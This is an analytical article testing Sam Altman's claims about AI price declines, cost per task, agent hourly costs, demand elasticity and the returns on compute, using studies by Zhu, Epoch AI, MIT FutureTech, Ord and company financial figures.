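Most of these indices count every listing equally, regardless of how many people use the model. Zhu could weight by use only for 56 models in 2025, with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many developers' models. In that group, the hedonic index fell about 7-fold a year without weights (1.94 in logs) and about 21-fold with them (3.07 in logs). Tenfold is within the margin of error of both. The sample is small and 2025 was the year the main index fell, but this is the best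 evidence in the study for Altman's claim. Prices may have fallen much faster for buyers than for the average listing, because buyers moved to the models that offered the most for the money.

### How the capability scale affects the index

A hedonic index, unlike the fixed-capability method, depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale, so errors in the scale can distort it even if they don't change the models' ranking.

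Zhu tested this with a contamination audit. His scale uses ten benchmarks, which he calls anchors, to link older models with newer ones. For nine of them, he could check whether models released in different years performed differently after accounting for overall capability, and on six they did. Contamination would produce that pattern, since newer models are more likely to have seen the questions, but other differences between models from different years could also explain it.

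He then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the price index fell more slowly. The table shows the index's yearly fall, in log units, under three ways of handling the error in each model's capability estimate.

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect ones |
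|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average for their month of entry | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Every estimate taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Removing the six benchmarks roughly halves β under the two lower treatments in the table. A lower β means the market charges less for each unit of capability, so the same gain in capability is worth a smaller fall in price. Under the main method, the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 is uncertain, and the interval for 0.34 includes zero. Zhu says he doesn't know which treatment is correct. The six results range from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year, so the choice matters a great deal for an official price index, but no treatment gives a result close to tenfold.

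Reasoning models usually write many more tokens than other models to do the same job. Epoch AI left them out of its study for this reason, but Zhu's index includes them, and a third of the index's fall in February 2025 came from DeepSeek-R1. The use of more tokens may therefore have offset part of the drop in price per token.

Zhu tried to settle this by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, but the result was inconclusive. Depending on the method, the quality-adjusted price per task rose by as much as 0.79 a year in logs or fell by as much as 0.58, and every interval included zero. Artificial Analysis, which supplied the token counts, had measured them only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same counts for all earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest at some level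 in the data behind *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), so they can't test the much faster fall found there.

The OECD also has a quality-adjusted price index. According to Zhu, it fell about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year (0.88 in logs). The index covers more than text and code, and its weights come from an assumed pattern of demand.

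### The estimates in one unit

The table converts all of these rates to the same unit, the number of times cheaper AI became in a year.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's claim | A given level of AI | Not stated | 10-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | Two OpenAI models | March 2023 to May 2024 | 4-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini | Two OpenAI models | March 2023 to July 2024 | 40-fold |
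| Appenzeller | Cheapest model at 42% on MMLU | November 2021 to November 2024 | 10-fold |
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model at 83% on MMLU | March 2023 to November 2024 | 12-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at many scores | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| OECD index | Whole market, several kinds of AI | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | Whole market, constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
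| Zhu, hedonic, weighted by use | 56 models on one marketplace | 2025 | 21-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Du, cheap models | Input prices, no quality adjustment | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold |
| Du, mid-priced models | Input prices, no quality adjustment | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Du, expensive models | Input prices, no quality adjustment | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2-fold |
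| Moore's law, as Altman states it | Doubling every 18 months | | 1.6-fold |
| Moore's law, usual version | Doubling every two years | | 1.4-fold |

Du's figures are the least useful for testing the claim. He sorts models by price into cheap, mid-priced and expensive groups, so a model that gets much cheaper can move into another group, and the trend for its original group then misses the price cut. He also does not hold quality constant. The trend line for expensive models explains only 3 per cent of the variation in their prices, which fits Altman's qualification that the fall applies to a level of intelligence once someone has achieved it. The newest and best models have not become steadily cheaper. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that o1 cost as much per output token as GPT-3 had at its launch.

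Altman called the fall in AI prices "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he described as a doubling every 18 months. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore's law* points out that the law describes a doubling about every two years. The 18-month figure comes from a separate prediction about chip performance by David House, an Intel executive. Because Altman's figure makes Moore's law look faster, it understates the difference he was describing.

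The price of the cheapest model at a fixed score has fallen much faster than Moore's law would imply, as Altman says. Even Epoch's slowest series falls ninefold a year. For the whole market since January 2025, the two rates are close. Zhu's main index falls by 0.51 a year in logs, and a doubling every 18 months corresponds to 0.46. Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not a price. A closer equivalent is computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

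### Why the rates differ

Prices across the whole market seem to have fallen slowly even while the cheapest price was falling fast. Epoch's data end in early 2025, roughly where Zhu's main series begins, so a later slowdown could explain the difference between their rates. But the OECD index covers almost the same months as Epoch's series for GPT-4's scores, and it fell only 2.4-fold a year. A longer version of Zhu's series, which starts in February 2024 and includes the months when Epoch's rates were highest, fell only 1.3-fold a year, with an interval that includes no fall at all.

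Yet following the cheapest model doesn't produce a tenfold fall in Zhu's data either. The lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell 1.6-fold a year to July 2026, and among those above the 75th percentile it fell 2.3-fold a year.

The choice of threshold probably explains the remaining difference. Each of Epoch's series begins when a model sets a record, so at first only one developer sells that level of performance and can charge a high price. The price then drops quickly as rivals catch up. In Zhu's test, 14 models had already passed the lower threshold at the start and 7 had passed the higher one, so much of that competition had already taken place. If so, the price of "a given level of AI" falls steeply when that level is new and slowly later, rather than at a single rate.

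A price already at a few cents also has little room left to fall. In July 2025, Altman made the bolder claim that OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence by more than tenfold a year for five years. That is a fall of more than 100,000-fold, which would take GPT-3's 2020 price of $60 per million tokens below $0.0006. In March 2026, the lowest price among the 318 models that Du collected was $0.01, so the price of GPT-3-level output can have fallen at most 6,000-fold on that list. Altman may have meant OpenAI's own costs or a higher level of intelligence, but list prices contradict his claim for GPT-3-level output, the only level that was on sale for the full five years.

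All of these studies use list prices. Large customers negotiate discounts, and providers charge less for work that can wait or for text that a model has recently processed. If discounts grew, buyers' actual prices fell faster than list prices. But if list prices fell at Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year, a buyer who paid the full list price in January 2025 would need a discount of about 93 per cent by July 2026 for their actual price to have fallen tenfold a year.

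The price a customer pays can also fall without any change in the cost of running the model. If a provider spends $1 to serve a million tokens and cuts its price from $5 to $1.25, the price falls fourfold with no technical progress. Spread over three years, that cut contributes a factor of 1.6 a year to the trend. The effect then stops, because the provider has almost no profit left to give up. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* tries to remove this effect by using only open-weight models. Any company can run those, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them.

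Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained the price drops, though it thought they might explain some of the drops. Du gives competition a larger role. He dates a break in the price trend to May 2024, when GPT-4o appeared and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14 per million input tokens. He also notes that DeepSeek-R1 came out at $0.55 when o1 cost $15, and concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, not cost. The price gap alone doesn't prove this, because DeepSeek could also have been more efficient or willing to sell at a loss. Competition was still pushing prices down in August 2026, when PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices in the previous six weeks.

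Better chips explain only a small part of a tenfold fall. If computing performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the remaining 6.7-fold has to come from smaller models, better software and thinner margins. Developers can keep improving the models and the software, but once margins are gone, the price can fall further only if serving gets cheaper.

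## Testing the tenfold fall on the cost of a finished task

Customers pay for tokens, but what they want is an answer or a finished piece of work, and the number of tokens this takes has changed as much as the price of each one. Suppose a user can tell when an attempt has failed and tries again, and every attempt has the same chance of success. The average cost of a finished task is then

cost = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success.

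An older model might cost $10 per million output tokens, answer a science question in 500 tokens and be right half the time. Each attempt would cost half a cent, so a correct answer would cost 1 cent. A newer reasoning model might cost $2.50 per million tokens, but generate 20,000 tokens before it answers and be right 80 per cent of the time. Each attempt would cost 5 cents, and a correct answer about 6 cents. The cost of a correct answer would therefore rise about sixfold even though the price per token had fallen fourfold.

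At a fixed score, the chance of success is the same at both dates, so the tester needs only prices and token counts. Zhu couldn't tell whether the cost per task had risen or fallen across the whole market, largely because he had no historical token counts. Two other teams do have them, and both found steep falls in cost for the cheapest models.

### Five to ten times a year

The five- to tenfold yearly fall in cost reported in *The Price of Progress* already accounts for token use. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, revised the paper in March 2026. They took the lowest price on offer for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks what AI models cost. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used, taken from Epoch AI's benchmark records, to get the cost of running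 a whole benchmark on each model.

The study covers GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models have to fix real software bugs. Whenever a model's price changed, the team counted it as a new data point. GPQA has 138 points from 93 models, but SWE-bench has only 21 from 19. For each benchmark, the team fitted

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error.

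β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at any one date, and β₂ measures how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. This is close to Zhu's hedonic formula, with a single benchmark in place of his capability scale and the cost of a run in place of the price of a token.

In the main sample, the team dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, the best deals available at each date. The table shows how many times cheaper it became over a year to reach a fixed score, with 90 per cent intervals. A figure below 1 means the cost rose.

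| Benchmark | Best deals | Best deals, open-weight only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

All three intervals in the first column include a tenfold fall, so these data don't contradict Altman, though two of the three central estimates are only about half his figure. The SWE-bench result is almost useless as a test. Only 13 points are left after the filter, so its interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. This is unfortunate because fixing software is the closest of the three to work that customers pay for. Coding agents also reread the same material many times at a discounted "cached" rate, and the team had to apply today's cached rates to earlier dates.

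The filter probably makes the fall look somewhat faster than it was for most buyers, because a later model stays in the sample only if it beats its predecessors on price or score. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that buyers who care about cost will pick from these models anyway, and that developers of the others may have been aiming at something else, such as speed. They also left out price increases that occurred when cheap providers stopped serving an old model, although customers who depended on that model did face those increases.

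Even so, the rates are far below the median of 50-fold a year in Epoch's earlier study of token prices. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons. They count the tokens used, and recent models use more. Their data begin in April 2024, so they miss any very fast earlier falls. They also have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, which makes it harder for a single cheap model to determine the trend.

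They cite a separate study by Erol and colleagues, which measured the expected cost of one correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. The AIME rate is less than a third of the 11.7-fold rate in the table, which is for similar problems, so the choice of models and dates clearly has a large effect on the result.

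The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA score and followed the cheapest in each. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom one, so prices for easy questions have fallen much more slowly than Altman describes. In the band from 40 to 60 per cent, the price dropped suddenly and a straight line fitted the data badly. Open-weight models showed no such drop, so the team suspects that competition between sellers of closed models caused it.

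### How much of the fall comes from better methods

The open-weight results also help separate technical progress from thinner profit margins. Among the best open-weight deals, the cost of a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on the AIME. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware of constant performance gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Dividing by that leaves 3.2 and 3.3, their estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms. They count better training data and smaller models that imitate larger ones as part of that gain.

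Comparing the first two columns of the table gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition. The full rate is 1.2 times the open-weight rate on GPQA and 2.5 times on the AIME. The yearly fall of 11.7-fold on the AIME is therefore the product of factors of about 3.3 from algorithms, 1.4 from hardware and 2.5 from competition. If margins could shrink no further and the other two factors continued, the rate would drop to 4.7-fold a year. However, the intervals are wide enough that competition might have contributed nothing, and the open-weight models may not have been at the technical frontier.

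The method can also produce odd results. Among all open-weight models, with no filter for good deals, the cost of a fixed GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Adjusting for hardware reduces that to 0.85-fold, which would mean that algorithms got worse. More likely, many open-weight models in the sample were never meant to be the cheapest way to answer hard science questions.

In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of input tokens had fallen almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. A reasoning model's chain of thought consists of output tokens, so a blended price with three parts input to one part output will overstate how much cheaper reasoning has become.

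### Epoch's estimate of thirteen times a year

*The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026 by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, gives a higher estimate. It found that the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. After a year at that rate, the cost is 0.53⁴, or about 8 per cent, of the original, which is a 13-fold fall.

Like the MIT team, they multiply prices by the tokens each model uses. They follow the cheapest model at each score, which assumes the user is always ready to switch. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article, lists the five benchmarks as the mock AIME, GPQA Diamond, the first three tiers of FrontierMath (very hard original mathematics problems), chess puzzles and a set of puzzles about an unfamiliar game.

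Costs fell most slowly on the two game benchmarks, by 39 to 43 per cent a quarter, and fastest on mathematics, by 50 to 52 per cent. Compounded over a year, these rates give falls of about 7- to 9-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Altman's tenfold is between the two ranges.

Pplware also reports that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. On average, it falls by 66 per cent a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches the score, and by 32 per cent a quarter (less than 5-fold a year) two years later. This supports the earlier suggestion that Epoch's and Zhu's token prices differ because a level of AI gets cheaper quickly while it is new and slowly afterwards. The slowdown appeared on three of the five benchmarks, and Emberson and Roodman did not test its cause.

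If this pattern holds, "about 10x every 12 months" is an average over capability levels of different ages. A company budgeting for a newly achieved capability should expect its cost to fall faster than that at first, and more slowly once the company has used it for two years.

The headline example is one of the faster falls in cost. In a summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that o3 could reach 75 per cent on GPQA for 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for about four hundredths of a cent. Pplware gives the fall as 725-fold. The score is adjusted for guessing, so a model that guessed among the four answer choices and got 25 per cent right would score zero. An adjusted score of 75 per cent corresponds to 81.25 per cent of questions right.

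A 725-fold fall over 18 months is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate. The release date used for o3 is also doubtful. Roodman and Bye give it as 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 itself in April. If the o3 price dates from April, the fall took about 15 months and the yearly rate is nearly 200-fold. Either way, the pair is a poor guide to the typical rate.

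To put 13-fold in perspective, Emberson and Roodman compare it with the price histories of other technologies.

| Technology | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | since 2023 | 13-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 2001 to 2025 | 1.84-fold |
| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 1.51-fold |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 1.16-fold |
| Household electricity in the United States | 1892 to 1973 | 1.05-fold |

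Roodman and Bye describe the price of AI as falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and six times faster than that of computing. These multiples are ratios of logarithms. The natural logarithm of AI's factor of 13 is 2.56, about four times the 0.61 for DNA sequencing's factor of 1.84. The price of computing fell for sixty years, though, while AI's record covers three. The other series track market prices for fairly uniform products, whereas "thought" covers a changing mix of services, as Emberson and Roodman acknowledge.

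Roodman and Bye's summary refers to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the measurements start in 2023 and that Epoch extrapolated the earlier years from the later trend and outside research. The five-year period therefore can't be used to check Altman's July 2025 claim of five years of falls of more than tenfold.

Besides the risk that models are tuned to benchmarks, Emberson and Roodman note that a good score is not the same as useful work, and that users save less than the figures imply because they don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. They warn against reading the numbers as exact, because the data cover three years and there are several reasonable ways to average them, but they consider it indisputable that the price has fallen very fast.

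### Cheaper tasks from dearer tokens

The cost of a task can fall even when the price per token rises. In his reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Denain compares two OpenAI models that scored roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million at its low setting. GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but Denain estimates that it was only about three times cheaper, because its tokens cost more. The two figures imply that the price per token rose nearly threefold.

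A price index based on tokens would therefore have shown a large price increase for a customer whose bill had fallen by two thirds. A threefold fall in eight months works out to about fivefold a year, at the bottom of Denain's "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold range for AI in general.

Developers can train models to reason more concisely, so that they use fewer tokens. Anthropic did so between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Denain. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate good reasoning written by a large one. Denain expects distillation to have limits, because a model below a certain size may never have strong general abilities as an agent, however well it is distilled, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. They also tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry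 over to other work.

A fall measured from one expensive starting point also needs extra care. The two estimates for o3-preview's cheaper setting are $27 and $200 a task, so if a model matched its score for $1, the cost would have fallen either 27-fold or 200-fold.

### The rising cost of the best model

The best available performance got more expensive even as a fixed level of performance got cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Across all models in their data, regardless of score, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars.

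A customer who spends $1,000 on AI this year will pay $100 to $200 for the same work to the same standard next year if the cost falls five- to tenfold. A customer who also spends $1,000 this year, but insists on the best model for the same number of tasks, will pay $3,000 to $18,000 next year if the cost per task at the frontier rises three- to eighteenfold. Altman's second observation describes only the first customer, so it is a poor forecast of what businesses that use the best models will spend.

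These rising costs also affect the test of Altman's first observation, because the resources in that observation include money spent on running a model. To find out how much benchmark progress goes with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose over time on the logit scale, both with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark constant.

| Benchmark, best deals only | Yearly gain in logits | With cost held constant | Reduction |
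|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA, a year's progress would raise a model's score from 50 to 79 per cent, but only to 66 per cent at constant cost, so about half the gain is associated with higher spending. On the other two benchmarks, most of the gain remains after adjusting for cost. In one comparison on the AIME, a model with a budget of 10 cents roughly matched the score that had required $1 about three months earlier.

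On GPQA, holding cost constant reduces the yearly gain by 39 per cent among all models but makes no difference among the seven record-holders. Seven models are too few to provide strong evidence, especially as their costs and scores rose together over time, which made it hard to separate the effect of cost from that of time. The association between cost and score may not be causal either. Newer models tend to cost more to run and also have better training, so the regression can attribute some of the effect of training to cost.

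Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the AIME and SWE-bench scores depended less on spending because the skills these benchmarks test gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's argument that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to use longer outputs, which do raise that cost.

### The hourly cost of agents

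Cost matters even more for agents, which may work on one task for hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord starts from METR's time horizon and asks what it costs to have an agent do a task at the limit of its ability. He divides this cost by the time the task takes a person. If running an agent on a task costs $20 and the task would take an engineer two hours, the agent's "hourly" cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes.

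METR's total spending on each model can't answer the question, because METR sometimes keeps running a model well after its performance has levelled off. Ord used a chart that METR had published for GPT-5, which shows how each agent's time horizon grows as its budget increases. He looked at two points on each curve:

- **The sweet spot** is where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Up to there, doubling the budget more than doubles the length of task the agent can do.
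- **The saturation point** is where extra spending has almost stopped helping. Ord places it where a 10 per cent increase in cost buys only 1 per cent more task length, and admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

The human engineers on the chart cost about $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. But their hourly costs rise steeply as the tasks get longer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

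The agent also fails half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon. By the formula at the start of this section, that doubles the cost of each success. At $240 an attempt, GPT-5 would cost $480 per finished two-hour task, compared with $240 for the engineer. This leaves out the time someone spends finding out that an attempt has failed.

On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep growing at this pace, and practical use of agents will fall further and further behind the trend.

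Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that the cost of an AI doing a task should be compared with what a person would cost, a point Denain also takes up in reply to Ord. Suppose an agent used to do two-hour tasks for $24 and its successor does eight-hour tasks for $96. The cost per task has risen fourfold, but so has the cost of hiring an engineer to do it, from $240 to $960, and the agent still costs a tenth as much. That increase comes from doing bigger jobs, and it could continue indefinitely without making AI uncompetitive. If the successor had cost $480, half the engineer's pay, its ability to do longer tasks would have come partly from spending more per unit of work, which can't go on for long.

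Ord's hourly cost already allows for task length in this way. He notes that if horizons and costs both tripled each year, AI would stay at the same multiple of the human cost. So his disagreement with Greenblatt is about the data, and the data are weak. The chart has few models, and METR had no final prices for o3 and GPT-5, so it based their costs on o1. Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. Since these two models are among the most expensive on the chart, correcting their costs could remove much of the upward trend. He also compares costs with horizons rather than release dates, so he doesn't directly show a rise over time.

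The method also tends to overstate hourly costs. An agent's time horizon at a given budget depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than the horizon, and these need the largest budgets. Suppose an agent needs a limit of $100 a task to reach a two-hour horizon, because some of the four-hour tasks it completes cost that much, while a typical two-hour task costs it $5. Dividing the limit by the horizon gives $50 an hour, but the agent typically spends only $2.50 an hour on two-hour tasks. A better test would record what each agent spent on tasks near its horizon, add the cost of failures, divide by the human cost of the same tasks and plot the result against release date.

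Such a test would cover only the best agents at the time of their release. Denain, writing for Epoch AI, raises this objection to a similar analysis by Ord, in which every model was state of the art at release. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a task that costs $240 with GPT-5 would cost $24 to $48 with a later model one year on. Ord accepts a version of this objection, since he expects users to have to wait for costs to fall after a model first reaches a given horizon. The wait might be short. If a new capability costs ten times what a customer will pay, the customer could afford it after one year if costs fall tenfold a year, or after about 17 months if they fall fivefold.

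### Whether lower prices lead to much more use

Altman's claim that "lower prices lead to much more use" is about the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. For large changes, economists divide the logarithm of the factor by which use grew by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. When the price falls, total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

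| Elasticity | Growth in use after a tenfold price fall | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10-fold | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | rises 3.2-fold |

The tester first has to decide what counts as use. Finished tasks of a set difficulty would be a better unit than the obvious one, token volumes, though far harder to count from outside. In the example at the start of this section, the newer model used 40 times as many tokens to answer the same question. If every customer switched to it and asked nothing more, token volumes would grow 40-fold with no extra work done. In the FrontierMath example, tokens fell 8.6-fold for the same score, so token volumes would understate any growth in the number of problems attempted.

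The supply of computing power loosely limits how fast use can have grown. One November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given task by about 3.2-fold a year, as on GPQA, that capacity could have handled roughly 15 times as many tasks of fixed difficulty as a year earlier. Growth on that scale would give an elasticity of about 1.05 with Epoch's 13-fold price fall, or 1.6 with the 5.3-fold fall on GPQA.

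These figures show only that enough capacity existed for spending to rise as prices fell. They don't measure demand. Developers may have used the extra capacity for larger models and longer reasoning instead of more tasks, or moved chips between training and serving customers.

Inside OpenAI, use has grown much faster than this. An October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that the company's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Twelve such doublings would be a 4,096-fold increase in a year, so the pace can hardly last. The growth is also weak evidence about the effect of prices, because the researchers work for the company that makes the models, and better agents would give them a reason to use more even if prices never changed.

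To separate the two causes, a tester needs cases in which the price changed but the model did not, and these are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose token price had changed after release.

Expected price cuts can even temporarily reduce use. Tom's Hardware asks why anyone would adopt a service now if a cheaper and more capable one is only weeks or months away. A company facing a large one-off cost to build AI into its work may have good reason to wait, but someone who needs an answer today does not.

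Open-weight models offer a more promising test, because several providers sell the same model at different prices. A tester could record how much use grows when one provider cuts its price while the others keep theirs. But customers who switch providers add nothing to total use, so the growth at one provider would overstate the market's elasticity. The tester would have to track the customers as well as the provider, and count only work they would not otherwise have given to any AI model.

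## Testing super-exponential value on company revenue

Elasticity also offers a way to test Altman's third observation, that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential. The observation relates value to intelligence, which has no agreed scale. But combined with his first observation, it relates value to resources, and companies publish some figures on both.

Let I be intelligence, R resources and V value.

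1. By the first observation, I = a ln R, where the constant a depends on the units of intelligence.
2. If value were merely exponential in intelligence, it would follow V = exp(bI) for some constant b.
3. Substituting the first formula into the second gives V = exp(ab ln R) = R^(ab).

So if value grows only exponentially with intelligence, it is a power law in resources. The exponent ab is the elasticity of value with respect to resources, which is the same at every level of spending. With an elasticity of 1, for example, ten times the resources always give ten times the value.

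Super-exponential value means that ln V curves upward when plotted against I. Since I is a constant multiple of ln R, ln V also curves upward against ln R. The slope of that curve is the elasticity, so Altman's third observation implies that the elasticity rises as resources grow. For example, if log₁₀ V = 0.25 (log₁₀ R)², going from 10 units of resources to 100 multiplies value by 5.6, and the next two tenfold increases multiply it by 18 and 56. The elasticity over these three steps is 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75.

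A constant elasticity, however high, makes value only exponential in intelligence, not super-exponential. For example, if value grew as the cube of resources, every tenfold increase in spending would multiply value by a thousand, but the elasticity would stay at 3.

Relabelling the scale of intelligence changes neither V nor R, so it can't affect this test. But the test covers two observations at once and can't separate them. A constant elasticity could mean that intelligence grows as the logarithm of R and value grows exponentially with intelligence, or that intelligence grows more slowly than the logarithm and super-exponential growth in value offsets this. Someone deciding how much to spend needs only the combined relationship between V and R.

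### Revenue against compute

OpenAI's chief financial officer has published three years of figures for the company's compute and revenue. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute". She gives compute in gigawatts of electrical power and revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The last two columns below are calculated from her figures, and the elasticity is again a ratio of logarithms.

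| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt | Elasticity since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion | 1.00 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | 1.04 |

An elasticity of about 1 in both years fits exponential rather than super-exponential value. The increase from 1.00 to 1.04 is in the direction Altman predicts, and it grows with a more precise run rate for the end of 2025. The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*, citing a report by The Information, gives that rate as $21.4 billion, which raises the second elasticity to 1.10. But rounding alone could produce a difference of this size. If 0.2 means anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and the other figures are equally imprecise, the elasticity for 2024 could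 be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9.

We would also expect an elasticity near 1 for reasons unrelated to the value of intelligence. The derivation assumes that resources are used to increase intelligence, but OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers. If it signs up twice as many customers for the same model at the same price, its revenue and the compute needed to serve them both double, but the model is no more intelligent. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster, which suggests that OpenAI is selling nearly as much as its compute can support.

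Revenue may also drive compute. In the same post, she writes that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". If OpenAI spent a fixed share of its revenue on compute at a fixed price per gigawatt, the elasticity would be exactly 1 regardless of how much its customers valued intelligence.

Gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more operations for the same power. If each gigawatt did 1.4 times as many operations as the year before (an invented figure), compute would have grown about 4.2-fold in 2024 rather than threefold, and the elasticity would be 0.77 for that year and 0.81 for the next. A steady improvement in chips therefore lowers both elasticities but hardly changes the difference between them, and the third observation is about that difference.

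OpenAI's run rate reached almost $50 billion in September 2026. By the same method, the company would have needed between 4.4 and 4.8 gigawatts by then for its elasticity to have stayed at 1, depending on which figure is used for the end of 2025. If OpenAI had less compute than that, its elasticity rose, and if it had more, its elasticity fell.

The result is very different for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, from the same months of 2025. These expenses grew 4.3-fold while revenue grew 13-fold, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute spending is about 1.8. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from $0.58 in the 2025 period to $1.77 in the 2026 period.

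An elasticity of 1.8 is high, but one interval gives only one slope, and the third observation predicts that the slope will increase. The latest quarter suggests the opposite. Anthropic's total operating costs, calculated from its revenue and operating profit or loss, rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, or 1.66-fold. Revenue rose 1.47-fold, an elasticity of 0.76. These costs include salaries and much else besides compute, and a company building capacity ahead of demand will have some quarters when costs grow faster than revenue, so this is weak evidence of a lasting decline in elasticity.

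### Revenue to late 2026

Three years of one company's compute data is too short a series to check for a bend. The table gives both companies' unaudited run rates.

| Date | OpenAI | Basis | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | company | $87 million (January 2024) | consultancy |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | company | $1 billion | consultancy |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | company | $9 billion | consultancy |
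| February 2026 | $25 billion | press report | | |
| May 2026 | | | over $47 billion | company |
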